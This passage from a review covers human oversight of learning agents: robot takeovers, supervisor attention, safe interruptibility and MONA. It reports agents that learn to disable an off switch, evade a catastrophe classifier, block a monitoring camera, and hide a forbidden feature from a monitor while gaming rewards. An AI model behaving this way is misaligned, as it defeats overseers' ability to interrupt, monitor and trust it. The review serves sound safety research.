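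An agent-gated robot can also fail to request help when it needs it. If the copies of the policy agree on a bad action and the critic wrongly predicts success, nobody checks the robot until the attempt has failed. That may be acceptable when the task is putting a ring on a peg, but not when a single mistake could injure someone.

### Sharing supervisors among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses software to decide which robot gets help when several need it at the same time. The software gives every robot a priority score at each timestep and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. A supervisor has to stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

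The researchers' preferred rule prioritizes robots that are stuck and need someone to reset them, then robots that are unsure what to do, and then robots that are likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, however, the rule leaves stuck robots idle. A poor policy would soon get stuck again, so supervisors are more useful steering other robots and producing training data.

To compare rules, Hoque, Chen and their co-authors define the return on human effort as the expected value of

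(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

for M supervisors and N robots. Human time is the time supervisors spend steering or resetting robots. Suppose two people look after four robots, which complete 100 tasks with 49 units of human time. The return is 0.5 × 100/50 = 1. If the robots completed the same number of tasks with 24 units, it would be 2.

In simulations with 100 robots and 10 software supervisors, the preferred rule had the highest return on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. When two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks, the rule still did best, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that a person may push a block in any of several equally good directions, so the policy divides its probability among them. The system treats this as uncertainty and requests help that the robot does not need.

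The simulations also assume that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. In the burden formula, this would make L zero. A real supervisor who joins a robot halfway through a task first has to work out what has gone wrong. The return on human effort also excludes the time supervisors spend waiting for a call, although an employer pays for it.

### Automating the takeovers

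An agent that calls for help needs less watching, but a person still has to provide the help. Three systems from 2026 automate much of that help too. All three build on HIL-SERL or its predecessor SERL, which has no human takeovers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the operator with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

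1. A person records one demonstration and picks two points on its path: a safe place to retreat to, and a place where the robot is in stable contact with the object.
2. While the robot practises, software compares its position with a section of the path that moves forward over time. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section, the software moves it there, unless this would take it backwards.
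3. If the robot makes less than 5 mm of progress in 20 timesteps between the two chosen points, the software moves it to the safe place and replays the demonstration from there to the contact point.
4. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software stops intervening, which leaves the policy free to improve on the demonstration.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks. The table shows how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL each had to train to reach that level. AutoSERL started with one demonstration, while HIL-SERL started with 20.

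| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB stick | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

In the plug task, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained robot needed only 54, so it did more than copy the demonstration. But the starting positions never varied in these comparisons, which suits a method that relies on a single path. A person still had to record whether each attempt succeeded.

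Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a learned model to decide when to intervene. It estimates how far the task has progressed, as a value V between 0 and 1, and steps in when progress stalls. The signal is

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σᵢ γⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ)

where ε is the progress expected per step, ΔV is the actual change in V at a step, and γ gives less weight to older steps. The sum covers a short window of recent steps. Suppose ε is 0.02 and V has not changed for five steps. Ignoring γ, the signal is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9. The system is therefore more patient near the end of a task, and one bad step is not enough to trigger it.

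When UniIntervene steps in, it searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation. It picks a later point in that attempt, when things were going well, and a separate policy steers the robot towards a similar state.

On five real tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL raised average success from 81% to 88% and cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The difference in success could be chance, since each method had only 100 test attempts, but human control fell by about half or more on every task. The human-control figures do not include the earlier takeovers that filled UniIntervene's memory. The method also needs successful and failed attempts to train its estimate of progress, and a person still has to help when the robot reaches a situation the memory doesn't cover.

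*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), the successor to UniIntervene, learns when to help while the robot learns the task. UniIntervene's rules for helping stay fixed during training, even though a robot needs less help as it improves. UniIntervene++ can leave the robot's policy in control, steer the robot towards a demonstrated path, or run a program that carries out the task with ready-made movements. It also withholds help at regular intervals to check how well the robot manages by itself.

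The researchers compared four systems on five tasks:

| System | Success | Steps under human control | Human input it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% | Demonstrations and all the takeovers |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% | One demonstration, two chosen points, success labels, some takeovers |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% | Earlier takeovers, examples of success and failure, some takeovers |
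| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% | Demonstrations, a program for the task, takeovers for safety |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its developers' tests. In one case, the gripper closed without catching a ring, and AutoSERL moved it back to the demonstrated path without trying the grasp again. On some tasks it never succeeded on its own, so an operator had to correct it.

UniIntervene++ automated the help rather than reducing it, since the robot was under human or automatic guidance for 56% of all training steps. Without the program, success fell to zero on both tasks the researchers checked. The program supplies much of the knowledge an operator would otherwise provide through takeovers, but the intervention rate does not include the effort of preparing it.

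Some of the human-control figures may also not be comparable. For tube insertion and whiteboard wiping, UniIntervene's figures are the same as in its original paper (15.8% and 10.9%), but HIL-SERL's rose from 30.2% to 39.7% and from 30.5% to 63.1%. The team may have reused its old measurements for UniIntervene and taken new ones for HIL-SERL, in which case the two sets may reflect different operators or habits.

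### Attention and skill

In a 100-minute training run with UniIntervene++, the operator would steer the robot for about 46 seconds but would still have to notice any unsafe movement in time to stop it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's failures as it does more by itself.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to software agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, and its constant requests for approval lead to the inattention that Anthropic reported among users of Claude Code. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it.

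They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make supervision even harder.

Mitchell and her co-authors cite stronger evidence for lapses of attention than for lasting loss of skill. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The evidence for loss of skill comes from research on other kinds of automation and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.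 In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people's results can improve with AI while their understanding gets worse.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested attention directly by asking 36 people who knew Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In each set of three tasks, the agent wrote correct code for one, code that visibly failed the automatic checks for another, and code with a hidden fault that passed the checks for the third. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

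Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Heart-rate and breathing measurements did not distinguish caught faults from missed ones, so a wrist sensor would not have helped detect the misses.

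The most serious objection to Mitchell et al.'s argument is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell et al. reply that a search engine only returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

The coding experiment partly supports both sides. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28% to 51%. This suggests people can learn to check more carefully, but the experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

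But participants were about as confident as before, and their extra care after a failure seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the view that a run of good results makes people less careful.

People who often delegated work to AI agents were neither better nor worse at catching faults, so the experiment shows no sign that regular use improves or harms supervision. Beginner programmers caught 17% of the hidden faults, while advanced programmers caught 57%. If long use of agents erodes programming skill, supervision will suffer, but testing whether it does would require following the same people for months or years.

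Mitchell and her co-authors suggest many remedies. A user could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, or review a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each command. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI to keep up their skills. Some of these measures take up time that the agent was meant to save, and users may dislike systems that slow them down.

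Another suggestion is to plant known errors and see whether the supervisor catches them. Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, but it could also help systems that learn from corrections. If an operator misses four in ten planted errors, that miss rate is a reason not to treat every step she left uncorrected as approved.

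## How corrections can teach the wrong lesson

Even an accurate, well-timed correction can teach an agent something its supervisor did not intend. If a person often stops a robot in one place, the robot may learn to avoid that place, and if the person often rescues it, it may learn to get into situations where it needs rescuing. The outcome depends partly on how the training method assigns credit for what happens after the correction.

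### A robot stopped at a doorway

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted to change its task. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

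An invented example shows how two standard algorithms differ. A delivery robot starts each day at a junction and earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel. The quick route takes two steps, one to reach a doorway and one to go through it. The long route takes four steps. On four days out of five, a person stops the robot at the doorway, where it stays until the day ends, earning nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

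Both algorithms use temporal-difference learning, but they move the value of each action towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took there, even if the person forced it.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being at the doorway | 1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |
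| Value of the quick route from the junction | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Value of the long way round | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Route the robot learns | Doorway | Long way round |

With Q-learning, the robot keeps going to the doorway and the person keeps stopping it, but with Sarsa, the robot avoids the doorway if the person stops it on more than 19% of days.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which the update after an interruption uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the robot keeps trying every action. If the person stopped the robot every day from the start, it would never learn what is beyond the doorway, so the probability of an interruption can approach 1, but only gradually.

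HIL-SERL's critic bases its estimates on the action that the current policy would choose next, so in principle human takeovers should not affect them. In practice, long takeovers still inflated the estimates. The proofs behind that expectation apply to tables with a separate entry for each action, not to neural networks.

### Which algorithms learn to prevent an override

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend this analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including a safety filter, a human override or physical damage. They tested four algorithms on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes its later actions partly random.

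| Algorithm | Treatment of changed actions | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Allows for them in later steps, but not in the current one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Allows for them in every step | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most total reward. If disabling the switch raises the total, the method favours policies that disable it, whatever the reason for the increase.

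No algorithm behaved correctly in both environments, because what keeps an algorithm from learning to interfere with the off switch also keeps it from learning the effects of the whisky. The designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both by choosing which actions to record. If the data contain the action the agent chose, rather than the random one that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it.

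In a third test, a supervisor checked the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it do the real task. The reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit in either setting. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable here, despite its lower reward, because its behaviour exposes the flaw.

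### Learning to rely on help

An override can also teach a system to seek out the situation that prompted it. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car without a task reward. Their method, HACO, assigned higher values to a person's takeover actions than to the car's own, much as Proxy Value Propagation does. Without a penalty for takeovers, the car could learn to drive towards the edge of the road, which forced the person to take over again. The researchers explain that the learned values reflected how well the person and the car did together, not how the car would do alone. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) and *HAIM-DRL* (2024) report the same behaviour with related methods.

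HACO therefore charges the car for each takeover, as RLIF does, but the charge depends on how much the two actions differ:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the person's)

The penalty is 0 if the car's action and the person's point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only to the first step of a takeover, because that is when the car chose the action the person objected to. A flat penalty worked less well because people react late, and the car may already be steering correctly when they take over. Any such penalty depends on the person's attention, since the car can avoid it just as well by making mistakes the person doesn't notice as by driving well.

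Automatic overrides raise the same problem. A shield is software that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that an agent with a shield never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents failed to learn the safety constraints when they got no feedback about blocked actions, but a penalty of 100 for each blocked action helped them learn. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also found that penalising each override improved training, in tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor.

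The record must also show which action the agent carried out. Suppose a robot tries to drive off a ledge and a shield stops it. If the data show "drove forward, nothing happened", the critic learns that driving forward is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises training the critic on the executed action.

Whether an agent should ignore an override depends on why it happened. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that the interruption is unrelated to the task, like the rain at the warehouse. Most corrections in robot training happen because the robot did something wrong, and a robot that ignored them would not learn from its mistakes. The robot should keep its preference for the quick route if the person at the doorway is only protecting a wet floor, but it should learn to go round if the room beyond is always off limits. A penalty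 of 1 for each blocked attempt would lower the value of going through from 1 to 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and Q-learning would then choose the long way too.

### Blocking catastrophes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether human overrides could let an agent learn without a single catastrophe. They forbade one outcome in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

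A researcher watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A classifier then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network partly lost what it had learned from rare mistakes as it kept training on safe play, so the classifier had to stay on.

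When the reward favours an outcome that a classifier is meant to block, training effectively becomes a search for the classifier's mistakes. In Road Runner, a player can collect more points by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. Blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An early classifier worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then found a way to die that looked unlike the classifier's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the rate by a factor of 20.

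The tests also covered only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, not ones caused by a much earlier mistake, like the espresso robot's bad grasp.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same examples from an agent that was already this careful would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game that takes much longer to explore, they estimate at least a year.

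Training a classifier to oversee an agent takes more work when the agent is safer. Human blocking is better suited to robots that learn in an hour or two, as many did with HIL-SERL, because one person can watch the whole run. But a rare catastrophe may not happen in that time, so the classifier would have no example of it.

### Steps that only look good

Blocking works if a person can recognise a bad action. It is harder when every step of a plan looks acceptable but the result is bad. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it multi-step if it requires at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone.

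An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how a model can learn the wrong lesson even when every step has its own reward. A language model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program to pass them. Another model rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. The language model then gets a reward for the tests its program passes.

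Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9, and the program later earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial (these numbers are invented). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the program's later reward as well as their own, so thorough tests get a total of 1.5 and trivial ones 1.9. The model therefore learns to write trivial tests, even though both kinds earn the same reward themselves.

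Step labels, such as those from a process reward model, do not remove this incentive if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The model then learns steps that look good and lead to a high final reward but are not necessarily good. This matters more for work that nobody can fully check than for a maths problem with a known answer.

### MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at time t to maximise

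rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

whereas MONA maximises only

rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. In the example, trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9 at the first step, so training does not favor trivial ones. TAMER also learns only from the trainer's immediate score, although its purpose was to make learning easier.

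Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, the agent has no incentive at a given step to influence later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the approval for the current step, for example by making an action seem more useful than it is.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Otherwise, later rewards would affect how the current step is rewarded. This rules out step labels generated by rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd's. In one test where the approval depended on how well a second, fixed model completed the task, the reward hacking returned.

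They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- In the programming task, ordinary training led the model to write the same trivial test ten times, with a program that passed it but did not solve the problem. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on hidden ones.
- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it in the summaries. MONA scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.
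- In a grid world, the agent should push one block into a hole, where a camera ends the attempt. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and scored twice, while MONA's agent pushed in one block as intended.

In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still did not mention it openly. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The monitor's penalty therefore doesn't seem to have caused the concealment.

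### What MONA gives up

MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. But MONA can outperform its overseer. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from the next state onwards, MONA's policy does at least as well as the expert.

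MONA can also look a few steps ahead before it relies on approval. In the grid world, looking further ahead made up for inaccurate approval, but looking too far ahead brought the reward hacking back. The researchers proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because it reduced performance.

MONA also does not prevent all reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just returned the expected answers to its tests, because this takes only one step. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

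Another criticism is that a model might learn to pursue long-term goals even if short-sighted training doesn't reward it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of such training for this reason in 2020. They accept that MONA only removes an incentive to game rewards and does not guarantee that the model won't do so for other reasons.

The approval in the grid world came from a formula that encoded the intended behaviour, and real overseers have no such formula. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the formula with classifiers trained on examples.

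| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from results that the original team had released, so they are not an independent replication. The third row comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. After so little training, the agent could barely push a block and usually failed at the task, so it had little chance to game the reward. The result therefore does not show whether learned approval would prevent reward hacking in a capable agent. Heath also did not repeat the two experiments with language models.
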